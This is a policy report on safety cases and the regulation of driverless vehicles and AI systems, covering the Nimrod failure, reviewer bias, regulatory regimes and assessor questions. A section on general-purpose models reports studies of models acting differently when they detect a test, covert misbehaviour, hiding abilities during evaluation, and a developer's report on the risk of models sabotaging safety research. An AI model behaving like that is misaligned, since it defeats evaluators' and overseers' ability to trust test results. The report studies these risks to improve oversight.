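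The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team produced a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. It should have identified the fire risk. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown successfully for some 30 years, and so had treated the work as a formality. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one involving the duct. BAE Systems then gave the project team the impression that the work was complete.

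The project team also wrongly classed the fire hazard as tolerable, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved work that it had not examined properly. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave calling the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He wanted safety cases to focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety.

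MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments and little time making anything safer. Supporters of safety cases can reply that the safety case did not put the duct beside the tank, and that a competent one would have found it. Both are right, but the Nimrod's safety case led people to believe that someone had checked for such hazards, which is worse than knowing that nobody has. A taxi company with millions of uneventful miles could easily make the same assumption about its cars.

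### Does arguing for safety encourage bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is more fundamental than poor work. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2016) objects that asking people to argue that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to show that a taxi stops for school buses will collect examples of it stopping. They are more likely to think of a remote worker giving the wrong answer if their task is to find out how the taxi might pass a bus.

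A regulator may also adopt the company's way of thinking after reading a long argument for its conclusion. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research which found that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, doubted that safety cases were especially vulnerable to this bias. On a mailing list for safety engineers, he asked why the people who certify civil aircraft did not suffer badly from it too (Ladkin, 2014). His example became weaker after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and investigators criticised the way Boeing's own employees had certified parts of the aircraft for the regulator. The crashes suggest that the bias can affect any form of approval, so replacing safety cases with another procedure would not remove it.

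One remedy is to require authors to attack their own conclusion instead of defending it, by searching for defeaters (reasons it might be wrong). But an author who wants approval can choose objections that are easy to answer, so someone else should also search for defeaters.

Independent reviewers can do this, but the Nimrod's safety case was flawed even though it had an independent adviser. Independence helps only if the reviewer has enough time, sees the underlying evidence and can refuse approval without losing the next contract.

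A third possibility is for a separate team to write the strongest case against deployment. Haddon-Cave suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases" focused on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that regulators should review a risk case alongside the safety case for an advanced AI system. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that using the two together would fail. For a high-risk system, it seems worth paying a few people to write a risk case, provided they do not report to the manager in charge of the launch.

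To measure how well these remedies work, researchers could plant one serious flaw in a realistic safety case, then ask some reviewers to assess it in the usual way and others to write the case against it. If 50% of the usual reviewers and 70% of those arguing against the case found the flaw, the study would need about 90 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also include sound safety cases, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every case would get a perfect score.

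Methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument also need to be tested in controlled experiments. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found that proponents of these methods usually offer a worked example with a plausible answer instead.

### What changes with a general-purpose model?

Unlike a brain-scan program, which does one task, many newer products use a large language model that can write a poem, a computer program or a medical note. Suppose a group of hospitals buys an assistant that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes, and a benefits office buys another that summarises claimants' files for caseworkers. Both rely on models from outside suppliers.

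The method can still work if the safety case covers the assistant rather than everything the model can do. The hospitals might claim that the assistant is acceptably safe for drafting notes that a doctor checks and signs. But staff can easily go beyond the stated use. A caseworker might ask the assistant whether a claimant seems dishonest, and it will probably produce a fluent answer. If 400 caseworkers each make 50 requests a day, and 3% are outside the approved use, the office has 600 such requests every day. A line in the staff manual is not enough, so the office has to block these requests or show that the answers do not influence decisions.

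The supplier may also change the model. Lee and colleagues point out that it can do so without notice and outside the system owner's control, so the owner cannot ensure that it keeps using the version it tested. The hospitals should therefore insist on a fixed version and advance notice of changes. They also need a practical way to repeat their tests. If a doctor takes six minutes to check each of 1,000 test notes, a full check takes 100 hours. But if software can reliably show that 900 of the new notes contain the same facts as the old ones, those notes can keep their earlier marks, and doctors can check the other 100 in ten hours.

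Another difficulty, Habli and colleagues warn, is that a model's headline accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will cope with conditions outside the test. An assistant's high score in a medical examination does not show that it will record a drug allergy mentioned by a patient with a strong accent in a noisy room, so the hospitals need to test that on their own consultations. If the assistant recorded every allergy in 1,000 representative consultations where a patient mentioned one, the 3/*n* formula would still allow a failure rate of 0.3%. With 2,000 such consultations a day, up to six notes a day could omit an allergy. If doctors caught 80% of those six omissions, about one a day would remain.

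A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes produced text suggesting it was being tested. As an example of reducing risk, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a new training method cut the rate of covert misbehaviour from over 10% to under 1%. But OpenAI and Apollo Research also found that models misbehaved less when their reasoning showed awareness of a test, and could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. A low rate of misbehaviour in testing may therefore underestimate the rate after deployment.

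The hospitals can deal with this problem fairly well by running the assistant silently on real consultations, with patients' consent, so that the test inputs are the same as those in ordinary use. This is much harder for rare dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, because testers have to invent the situation.

### Four approaches and where they disagree

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to describe a safety case for the most advanced general-purpose models. It divided the safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope could be open-ended, such as access for anyone with a free online account. The paper's example concentrated on catastrophes.

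It used an inability argument, in which a model counts as safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Testers would look for dangerous abilities and allow a margin for improvements that users might achieve through better prompts or further training. If later improvements exceeded the margin, the developer would need a new safety case.

The example's objective was to keep the yearly chance of an event that killed at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. Operating experience alone could support that figure only after about 30 million years without such an event, so the argument would depend almost entirely on expert judgement about what the model could do. Buhl and colleagues offered the example as an illustration and did not claim it would be sufficient. They acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly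 considered them effective.

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Habli and colleagues published in 2025, puts the model inside a larger safety case. The case has four linked parts, shown here for the hospitals' assistant.

| Part of the argument | What the hospitals would have to show |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Patients benefit fairly, and none bears the risk without the benefit |
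| System | Doctors have time to check the notes, and errors do not reach the pharmacy unnoticed |
| Model for a specific purpose | The version adapted for medical notes records allergies and doses correctly |
| General-purpose model | The underlying model's dangerous abilities are absent or under control |

Habli and colleagues argue that developers' descriptions of dangerous abilities often include assumptions about society. For example, a model can help a non-expert make a biological weapon only if that person has the intent and resources to do it. They say a safety case should separate what the model does from the conditions that turn it into harm. But they accept that some behaviour is worrying in any setting, such as hiding abilities during tests, and want developers to show that their models do not do it. They compare such faults to common-cause failures, because one faulty model can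 affect thousands of products.

The BIG argument is more useful than Buhl and colleagues' approach for a hospital or benefits office, because it covers the people who use the model. But its examples come from separate projects, including a drone, a wildfire detector and a robot that helps people dress, so they show how each part might work but not that one organisation can complete all four. Habli and colleagues themselves call for case studies of real systems.

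Two of the 2026 papers take different views of the older engineering methods. Feakins and colleagues think those methods still apply, and that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the practice. They criticise one published example for supporting a claim about cyberattacks directly with evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. They also question definitions that count only catastrophes, asking whether a model's pursuit of the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars. For a benefits office the answer has to be no, because a family can lose its home long before the damage reaches that level.

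Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative that covers deception by a model and its potential to assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, their argument addresses controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Because the evidence comes from several published studies rather than one real model, the sketch outlines a better argument but does not yet show that a developer could complete one.

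Lee and colleagues think traditional methods are not enough on their own, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They propose reusable templates with links to live test results, so the safety case can change with the model. But Feakins and colleagues warn against turning safety arguments into fixed standards. A template can help a hospital remember to consider supplier updates, but staff may also just fill in the boxes, as the Nimrod team did. The hospital should have to explain any part of the template it left unchanged.

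Part of the disagreement is about who writes the case. A model used in a hospital needs both an argument about dangerous abilities and an argument about that hospital's patients and staff. The developer should make the first, because a hospital cannot test whether the model would help build a weapon. The second should come from the hospital, since the developer cannot describe every hospital that will use the model.

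### What one developer has published

Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, is one of the closest things to a safety case that an AI developer has released. It assesses whether the company's models, mainly Claude Opus 4, might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research inside the company. It concludes that the risk is "very low, but not completely negligible".

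| Part of a full safety case | Does the report contain it? |
|---|---|
| Top claim and scope | Yes, for named models and one type of danger |
| Argument | Yes, it considers several routes to harm and explains why each is unlikely |
| Evidence | Partly; it covers the model's behaviour in tests and the company's monitoring, but the public version omits some details |
| Acceptance criterion | No measurable threshold set beforehand |
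| Independent challenge | Yes, from a separate internal team and from METR, an outside evaluator |
| Use throughout development | No; Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, months before it published the report |

The outside review is a strength. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the reasoning, and the public can read both documents. The main weakness is that the argument was completed after the release, so it could not have stopped it. Without a threshold, it is also hard to say what evidence would have made Anthropic withdraw the model.

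If the hospitals' assistant used the same model, the report could support only the last of the four parts of their BIG argument.

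## What should regulators demand?

In California, a company cannot open a driverless service to the public until the state's DMV approves its application. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a federal bill, would let a company sell driverless vehicles nationwide once it wrote a safety case, which officials would see only if they asked for it. Other regimes fall between these two.

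| Regime | What the company must show | Who checks before launch | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's vehicle rules | A description of the safety case, test miles and no "unreasonable risk" | The DMV, with outside experts if it wants them | In force |
| SELF DRIVE Act | A safety case for each version of the driving system | Nobody routinely | Stalled bill |
| NHTSA's planned rule | That the vehicle passes tests of its driving | Probably the manufacturer, as with other US vehicle standards | Not yet proposed |
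| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | That the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | The government | Passed; full operation planned for 2027 |
| UN and EU vehicle approval | Documents, sound safety management and test results | An approval authority or a testing body it appoints | EU rules since 2022; new UN rules in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Risk management, suitable data, human oversight and accuracy | The supplier itself for most stand-alone software | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
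| NHS England's clinical safety standards | One safety case from the software supplier and another from the hospital | A registered clinician in each organisation | In force |

The AI Act's earlier date applies to stand-alone software for purposes such as recruitment and benefits, and the later one to AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Cars have their own approval law, so the high-risk duties do not apply to them directly. The English health standards are the closest to what this report describes, because the supplier and the hospital must each argue for the safety of the part it controls. But both clinicians work for organisations that want to use or sell the software.

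### The unfinished federal rules

Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. It would be the first federal statute dedicated to autonomous vehicle safety, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A rewritten text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), followed three days later. A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, the leading Democratic sponsor, withdrew her name and voted against it, but still expected the parties to agree eventually.

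House committees had not agreed on rules for driverless vehicles by June (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The committee responsible for car safety passed a vehicle bill with no major provisions on driverless cars. A second committee voted 62–2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill that would require safety cases for driverless lorries and buses. The full House has not voted on that act and probably won't before the new Congress meets in January, according to Davis (2026) in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*. Both bills will lapse then if they have not become law. The current road programmes expire on 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*), but Congress can extend them again without passing either bill.

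NHTSA is working on a different kind of rule, based on the driving tests mentioned earlier. It plans to seek public comment and finish the rule by January 2029, when the president's term ends. Morrison wants the tests to be objective enough that a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", Claims Journal reports. A safety case cannot offer that certainty, because an assessor has to judge whether its argument is good enough. But a vehicle can pass every test on a fixed list and still fail in a situation the list doesn't cover.

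NHTSA is also paying $5 million for a three-year consortium to develop performance standards, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026). The campaign group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety replied that the consortium should not replace binding federal rules. The consortium started in July 2026, so its last results may arrive about six months after NHTSA hopes to finish the rule.

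### What counts as "unreasonable risk"?

California's previous rules required the DMV to approve vehicles that were "safe to operate on public roads". Under the new text, the DMV must be satisfied that the driving system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". "Exacerbating injury" fits the Cruise crash, in which a car dragged a woman it had already hit. Neither version specifies how much risk is reasonable.

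The law's vagueness is sometimes useful. If it had required only that driverless cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, the DMV would have struggled to justify barring Waymo from freeways before one of its cars hit a road worker.

The vagueness also has drawbacks. Two officials could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence, and if a company challenges a refusal, the department has no threshold to cite at the hearing.

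Congress has tried other wording without solving the problem. The SELF DRIVE Act originally used almost the same phrase as California, and in the rewritten text the test is whether the vehicle "meets the need for motor vehicle safety". Existing federal law defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk, so the new wording means much the same as the old. The lorry provisions in the BUILD America 250 Act are clearer, because the test is whether the vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. But a fleet could meet that standard on average and still keep driving into construction closures.

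It makes sense for the DMV to keep its broad standard and explain how it applies it. The department could ask every applicant for measurable acceptance criteria on four subjects:

- injury rates, compared with those of careful human drivers
- people who face a higher risk than average, such as wheelchair users
- events that could affect the whole fleet at once
- known improvements that the company has decided not to make.

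A regulator could also publish short reasons for each approval, refusal and restriction. After 10 or 20 decisions, new applicants would have a fair idea of what it would accept.

### A full safety case or a description?

California asks manufacturers to describe their safety case, including the 14 elements set out earlier, and the evidence behind it. The California DMV says no single standard covers automated driving, so it wants each manufacturer to state which standards and methods it used. Under the new UN rules, assessors examine the claims in the safety case itself. British offshore operators must submit their safety cases for acceptance.

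The SELF DRIVE Act would require companies to write a safety case for every version of a driving system, but not to submit them routinely. A company that released software weekly would have to write or revise 52 safety cases a year, and NHTSA might read none of them until after a crash. The rewritten text also lists some important contents as optional, including how the company manages safety, checks software changes and monitors its vehicles in service. Those parts would have been the most likely to catch the 2025 update that led Waymo cars to drive past stopped school buses.

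A company has good reasons to prefer to describe its evidence to regulators rather than hand it all over. The full evidence may run to thousands of pages and be out of date within weeks. Officials who receive all of it may not read any of it properly, and storing it on a government server gives competitors and hackers another place to obtain it.

But the company decides what goes into the description. A well-written summary of the Nimrod's safety case, for example, could easily have hidden its unresolved hazards.

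The DMV can check a sample of the links between claims and evidence in a safety case, since its rules already let it request any further information it needs to assess safety. Suppose a safety case has 200 such links, and 20 are faulty because the test used old software or the report doesn't support the claim. An official who checks 20 links at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one fault. If only one link is faulty, the chance falls to 10%. Because random sampling can detect careless work but will probably miss a single fatal mistake, the official should also check every link for the few most dangerous hazards.

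A company can file just a description of its safety case, provided that officials can read the full case and routinely do so before approval. If officials wait for a crash before asking for it, as the federal bill would allow, they lose the main advantage of having a safety case.

### Who should review it, and who should pay?

Outside review is optional in California, where the DMV's review "may involve consultation with third-party experts". European approval authorities rely heavily on specialist testing bodies. The AI Act lets most suppliers of stand-alone high-risk software assess themselves. Neither version of the SELF DRIVE Act requires an independent reviewer.

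An independent reviewer is more likely than the argument's author to notice what it leaves out, and few licensing departments employ people who can judge a neural network's training data. Companies can object that competent reviewers are scarce, that many also work for competitors, and that a long review delays improvements as well as mistakes. Independence also doesn't guarantee careful work, as the Nimrod review found.

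Who hires the reviewer matters, because a reviewer whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Britain's nuclear and offshore regulators have a better arrangement, in which their own staff assess the safety case and the operator pays for their time.

California charges $3,275 to process an application for a deployment permit. If a reviewer costs $150 an hour, the fee covers about 22 hours of review. Three reviewers for eight weeks would take 960 hours and cost $144,000. For a fleet of 3,000 taxis, roughly the size of Waymo's, that is $48 a car. A large company could easily afford this, and taxpayers have no obvious reason to pay it.

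A regulator needs some experts of its own as well as money, because an office that sends everything to consultants can't tell whether they did the work well. Under California's rules, officials have 30 business days to decide whether an application is complete and another 30 to list any deficiencies. In that time, a small team has to understand the argument, choose what to sample and ask useful questions. HSE's offshore assessors raised hundreds of issues, which a department that only checks whether each heading has text under it probably couldn't have done.

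The same problem would arise in Washington. Janice Schakowsky, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that considered the SELF DRIVE Act, said in her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) that NHTSA "must have the resources they need". If Congress required safety cases without paying for people to read them, companies would pay to write them and the public would get little benefit.

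Regulators should require independent review of driverless fleets and of software that can stop someone's income. The regulator should choose the reviewer and bill the company. The reviewer should report to the regulator and the company at the same time, so that the company cannot ask for a softer draft first.

### Should outage and emergency tests be compulsory?

None of the regimes in the table clearly requires a company to demonstrate that its whole fleet can cope with a blackout. California comes closest. A driverless-car company there must certify that it monitors its cars through a redundant communications network, and describe what happens if the link fails. Since 1 July 2026, it has also had to certify that it has the emergency hotline and other responder tools described earlier. But it doesn't have to show an official that any of them work when hundreds of cars need help at once.

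San Francisco's transport agency requested the plans and exercises after the blackout. City leaders also support Representative Mullin's federal bill on emergency response, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The BUILD America 250 Act takes a less direct approach, in which a committee of companies, unions, police, insurers and safety groups would recommend, among other things, how many driverless lorries one remote worker could safely be responsible for. Such a limit would have helped in the blackout, when Waymo's remote staff fell behind.

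In a power cut, many driverless cars may wait for the same few people to answer a question. Human drivers don't depend on shared staff in this way, so developers would have a weak objection if they argued that people can get a licence without rehearsing a power cut. Two other objections are harder to dismiss: a realistic exercise with hundreds of cars could itself block an ambulance, and a company may tune its cars to a fixed test without making them safer elsewhere.

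The methods described earlier largely address both. The company can simulate most of the fleet, and the regulator can keep the exact test settings secret until the day of the test.

Regulators should require the test before launch and again whenever the fleet has grown by, say, a quarter. Under California's current rules, a company with a deployment permit must apply again before it changes its hours, enters a new area or raises its top speed by more than 15 mph, but not before it doubles its fleet. For the risk of a blackout, the number of cars matters more than a one-hour change in when they start operating.

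### Do minimum mileages help?

California is the only regime in the table that makes companies drive a fixed distance before they can apply to deploy.

| Vehicle | Test miles before a first permit | Test miles before a major change |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicles | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy lorries | 500,000 with a driver and 500,000 without | 250,000 |

Lorry companies can drive most of these miles in other states if they supply the same reports that California requires for testing. At least 100,000 of the driverless miles for a first permit must be in California.

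A required minimum of road testing is easy to check and hard to dispute. It keeps out companies that have tested only in simulation, and it forces developers to encounter some of the unusual situations on real streets before they carry paying passengers.

As proof of safety, though, the numbers are arbitrary. As explained earlier, 50,000 miles without a crash rules out only a very bad car. The requirement is also much harder for small companies to meet. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in late 2025, so it could cover the distance in a little over four hours. A start-up with five cars that each drove 100 miles a day would need 100 days.

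The rules require testing "throughout the intended operational design domain" but set no minimum for each part of it. A company could drive 49,000 miles on dry afternoons and only 1,000 on wet nights, when its cars are most likely to fail. A better rule would keep a modest total mileage and add minimum numbers of encounters that matter for the particular service, such as 300 pedestrians crossing unlit streets or 300 lane closures. With no failures in 300 encounters of one type, the company could claim a failure rate below about 1% for that type. Driving on empty roads, however far, provides less evidence of how the cars handle pedestrians. The company could stage dangerous encounters on a test track, which would avoid waiting for them to occur and exposing unprotected people to them.

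### What should companies have to publish?

California's deployment rules do not require manufacturers to publish their safety cases. A manufacturer must tell local authorities where, when and in what conditions its cars will drive, and whom to contact. A city can use this information to prepare for the cars' arrival but cannot learn from it how many could stall in a blackout.

The SELF DRIVE Act would create a national database of crashes and require companies to report their mileage each quarter. NHTSA would publish the data, subject to the usual protection for confidential business information. State and local agencies would also receive crash information, but would have to keep the confidential parts secret.

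The database would have two weaknesses. It would cover only crashes, so a car that blocked a fire engine for half an hour without touching anything would not appear. The mileage reports would normally end after five years, leaving researchers with crash counts but no mileage to compare them with. States could not demand their own reports on the same crashes, although California's reports on immobilised cars could probably continue.

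Companies' objections to publication, described earlier, deserve some weight, because a company that publishes early lets its rivals learn from its experience. But Waymo expanded its service after releasing its count of stoppages in the blackout. Secrecy also harms the industry, because a hazard that one company discovers may exist in every other company's cars.

The US FDA publishes summaries of the evidence behind many of the medical devices it allows on the market, but keeps manufacturing secrets confidential. A similar division between public and confidential material could work for driverless cars and benefits software.

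| Publish | Show only to regulators and reviewers |
|---|---|
| The main claims and the reasoning that connects them | Source code and detailed system designs |
| The operating domain and acceptance criteria | Exact test settings that the regulator will use again |
| Test results, including failures | Security weaknesses that an attacker could use |
| Serious incidents, stoppages and how long they lasted | Names and medical details of people involved |
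| The reviewer's conclusion and any unresolved doubts | Contracts and prices |

The company should have to justify each deletion in writing. The regulator should set a date for reconsidering it, since last year's staffing information is less useful to a competitor than next year's. Fire departments also need some details that the public does not, such as how to disable a particular car, and they should get them before the service begins.

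### Should someone be personally liable?

Whoever completes a plan or report in a California deployment application must sign it and certify, under penalty of perjury, that its contents are correct. Britain's Act goes further by letting prosecutors charge the person the company nominated to answer for its safety information. The SELF DRIVE Act would rely on existing civil penalties and does not require a named person to sign the safety case. Under the AI Act, a company that gives authorities misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover.

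Cruise's conduct is the best argument for making executives personally liable. Its report left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and an executive who faced prosecution would probably have read that report more carefully.

People may sign only claims that nobody can prove false. To protect themselves, an engineer might replace "the car stops for school buses" with "the car is designed to respond appropriately to school buses", which is useless to the regulator. A company could also give the job of signing to a junior employee who has no power to delay a launch. California's wording allows this, since the person who completes a report may have little to do with the decision to release the cars.

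A fair rule would require a senior executive to sign the top claim and the list of known doubts. It would punish deliberate or reckless falsehoods, including omissions, but not honest predictions that turn out wrong. It should also set a short deadline for corrections, since Cruise repeated its omission in its next report. Engineers who disagree with the conclusion should be able to record their objections in the safety case, so that the executive cannot later deny knowing about them.

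### When can a regulator refuse, restrict or withdraw permission?

California has the fullest powers of the American regimes. Besides imposing the restrictions described earlier, the DMV can refuse, suspend or revoke a permit. It normally gives 30 days' notice before a suspension, but can act immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information. The company can ask for a hearing. Deployment permits don't expire, so these powers are the department's main way to revisit its decision unless the company applies for a change.

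Britain's Act similarly allows the government to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. NHTSA has strong powers to order recalls, but it does not approve vehicles before sale. American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards.

The SELF DRIVE Act would keep that system and restrict the states. If a manufacturer had developed a safety case, a state could not prohibit "in whole or in part" the sale or introduction of its driving system. States would keep their traffic laws and some authority over how vehicles operate, but the rewritten text protects that authority only where it is unrelated to the system's design, construction or performance. California's freeway ban was a response to how Waymo's cars performed near construction work, so Waymo could argue that the Act overrode such a ban. California could reply that it was regulating the use of its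 roads, and a court would probably have to decide.

Manufacturers have a reasonable argument for a single national rule. Each of the 50 states could demand a different safety case for the same car, and a lorry that crosses three states in a day can't change its software at each border. A local official might also refuse a permit because of pressure from taxi drivers, regardless of the evidence.

Recent experience suggests that states should keep the power to act quickly. The DMV restricted Waymo within days of the Route 101 incident, whereas NHTSA set no deadline for a fix in its July letter about emergency scenes. San Francisco officials know which of the city's streets fire engines use, and a federal office is unlikely to know that for every city.

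It would be sensible for a federal agency to review the driving system and for states to control where and when the cars operate, and how many. Until a federal official has to read and accept the safety case, Congress should not stop states from requiring permits. As written, the SELF DRIVE Act would make states defer to a safety case that nobody in government may have seen.

California's powers need one adjustment. The DMV may immediately suspend vehicles whose driving system is under an open federal recall. That is reasonable when the fault is still present, but it could make a company reluctant to announce a recall for a fault it has already repaired. The department should promise not to suspend cars for that reason alone if the company reports promptly and can show that the fix works.

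### Small companies and low-risk uses

All seven demands cost money, and large companies can spread the cost over more vehicles. The $144,000 review in the earlier example comes to $48 a car for a fleet of 3,000 but $14,400 a car for a fleet of ten. If every applicant faced the same bill, the market might end up with only one or two taxi companies, and passengers would have less choice when one performed badly.

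A start-up's car can injure a pedestrian as badly as an established company's, so regulators should base their demands on how much harm a system could do, how many people it could affect at once and whether the damage is reversible. California already does some of this by requiring only 10,000 test miles for low-speed vehicles. A shuttle at 15 mph has one-ninth of the kinetic energy it would have at 45 mph, so a smaller burden of proof is reasonable. The BUILD America 250 Act would require a person on board a driverless lorry carrying hazardous materials, but not on most others.

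| Possible harm | Example | Reasonable demands |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to correct | Software that suggests which form a claimant needs | A page stating the use, the test results and whom to contact; no approval |
| Serious, but limited in scale | A slow shuttle on a campus, or a brain-scan queue at one hospital | A short safety case, an outside reviewer and a test of what happens when the system stops |
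| Severe, widespread or hard to undo | A citywide taxi fleet, or software that stops benefit payments | All seven demands, adapted to the use |

Mileage doesn't apply to benefits software, so the office would need a minimum number of past claims instead. Its outage test would remove a data feed, and its emergency test might measure how quickly staff could restore a payment to someone facing eviction.

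The first category also needs a safeguard against misuse, because a company could describe its software as merely suggesting a form when caseworkers use it to reject people. The regulator can check a few of these one-page statements each year against what staff do with the software.

Regulators can help small developers without lowering standards. They could base review fees on fleet size, much as the FDA charges small firms less to review their devices. They could publish scenarios and examples of good safety cases so that start-ups don't have to develop everything themselves. They could also approve a service in stages. A company might begin with ten cars and a short safety case limited to a few streets, then add evidence as it expanded to 100 cars and then 1,000. The first stage would require less evidence about fleet-wide failures, because ten stalled taxis wouldn't cause a citywide emergency,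 but just as much evidence that each car stops for a child.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor with limited time can use this list to test a safety case. A good answer points to evidence that the assessor can open and check.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What may the system do, where and for whom? | The stated use and operating domain, with tests of what happens at the limits |
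| What result would have shown the top claim to be false? | Acceptance criteria with dates that show the company set them before testing |
| How did the company look for hazards? | Analyses by at least two methods, and a record of hazards that people added later |
| Which single event could disable several safeguards? | A fault tree that includes shared power, networks, data and staff |
| Do the results apply to the version in use? | Software and hardware versions on every test report, and repeat tests after changes |
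| Which tests did the system fail? | A complete log of runs, including repairs and retests |
| Why should anyone trust the simulator? | Matching track and simulator runs that engineers did not use to adjust it |
| What happens when the whole fleet or caseload needs help at once? | A load test at full size that continues until the service breaks |
| Can a stranger stop or correct the system in an emergency? | Timed drills with untrained responders, or appeals with payments at stake |
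| Who is worse off than before? | Error rates and delays for each group, as well as the average |
| Do the people who supervise it catch its mistakes? | Their results on planted errors during an ordinary shift |
| What is the best argument against approval? | An independent reviewer's report, with the company's reply to each objection |
| What would make the company stop the service? | Indicators with thresholds, and the record of a rehearsal in which someone used them |
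| Who answers for the case if it is false? | A senior executive's signature, and a list of corrections since the first version |
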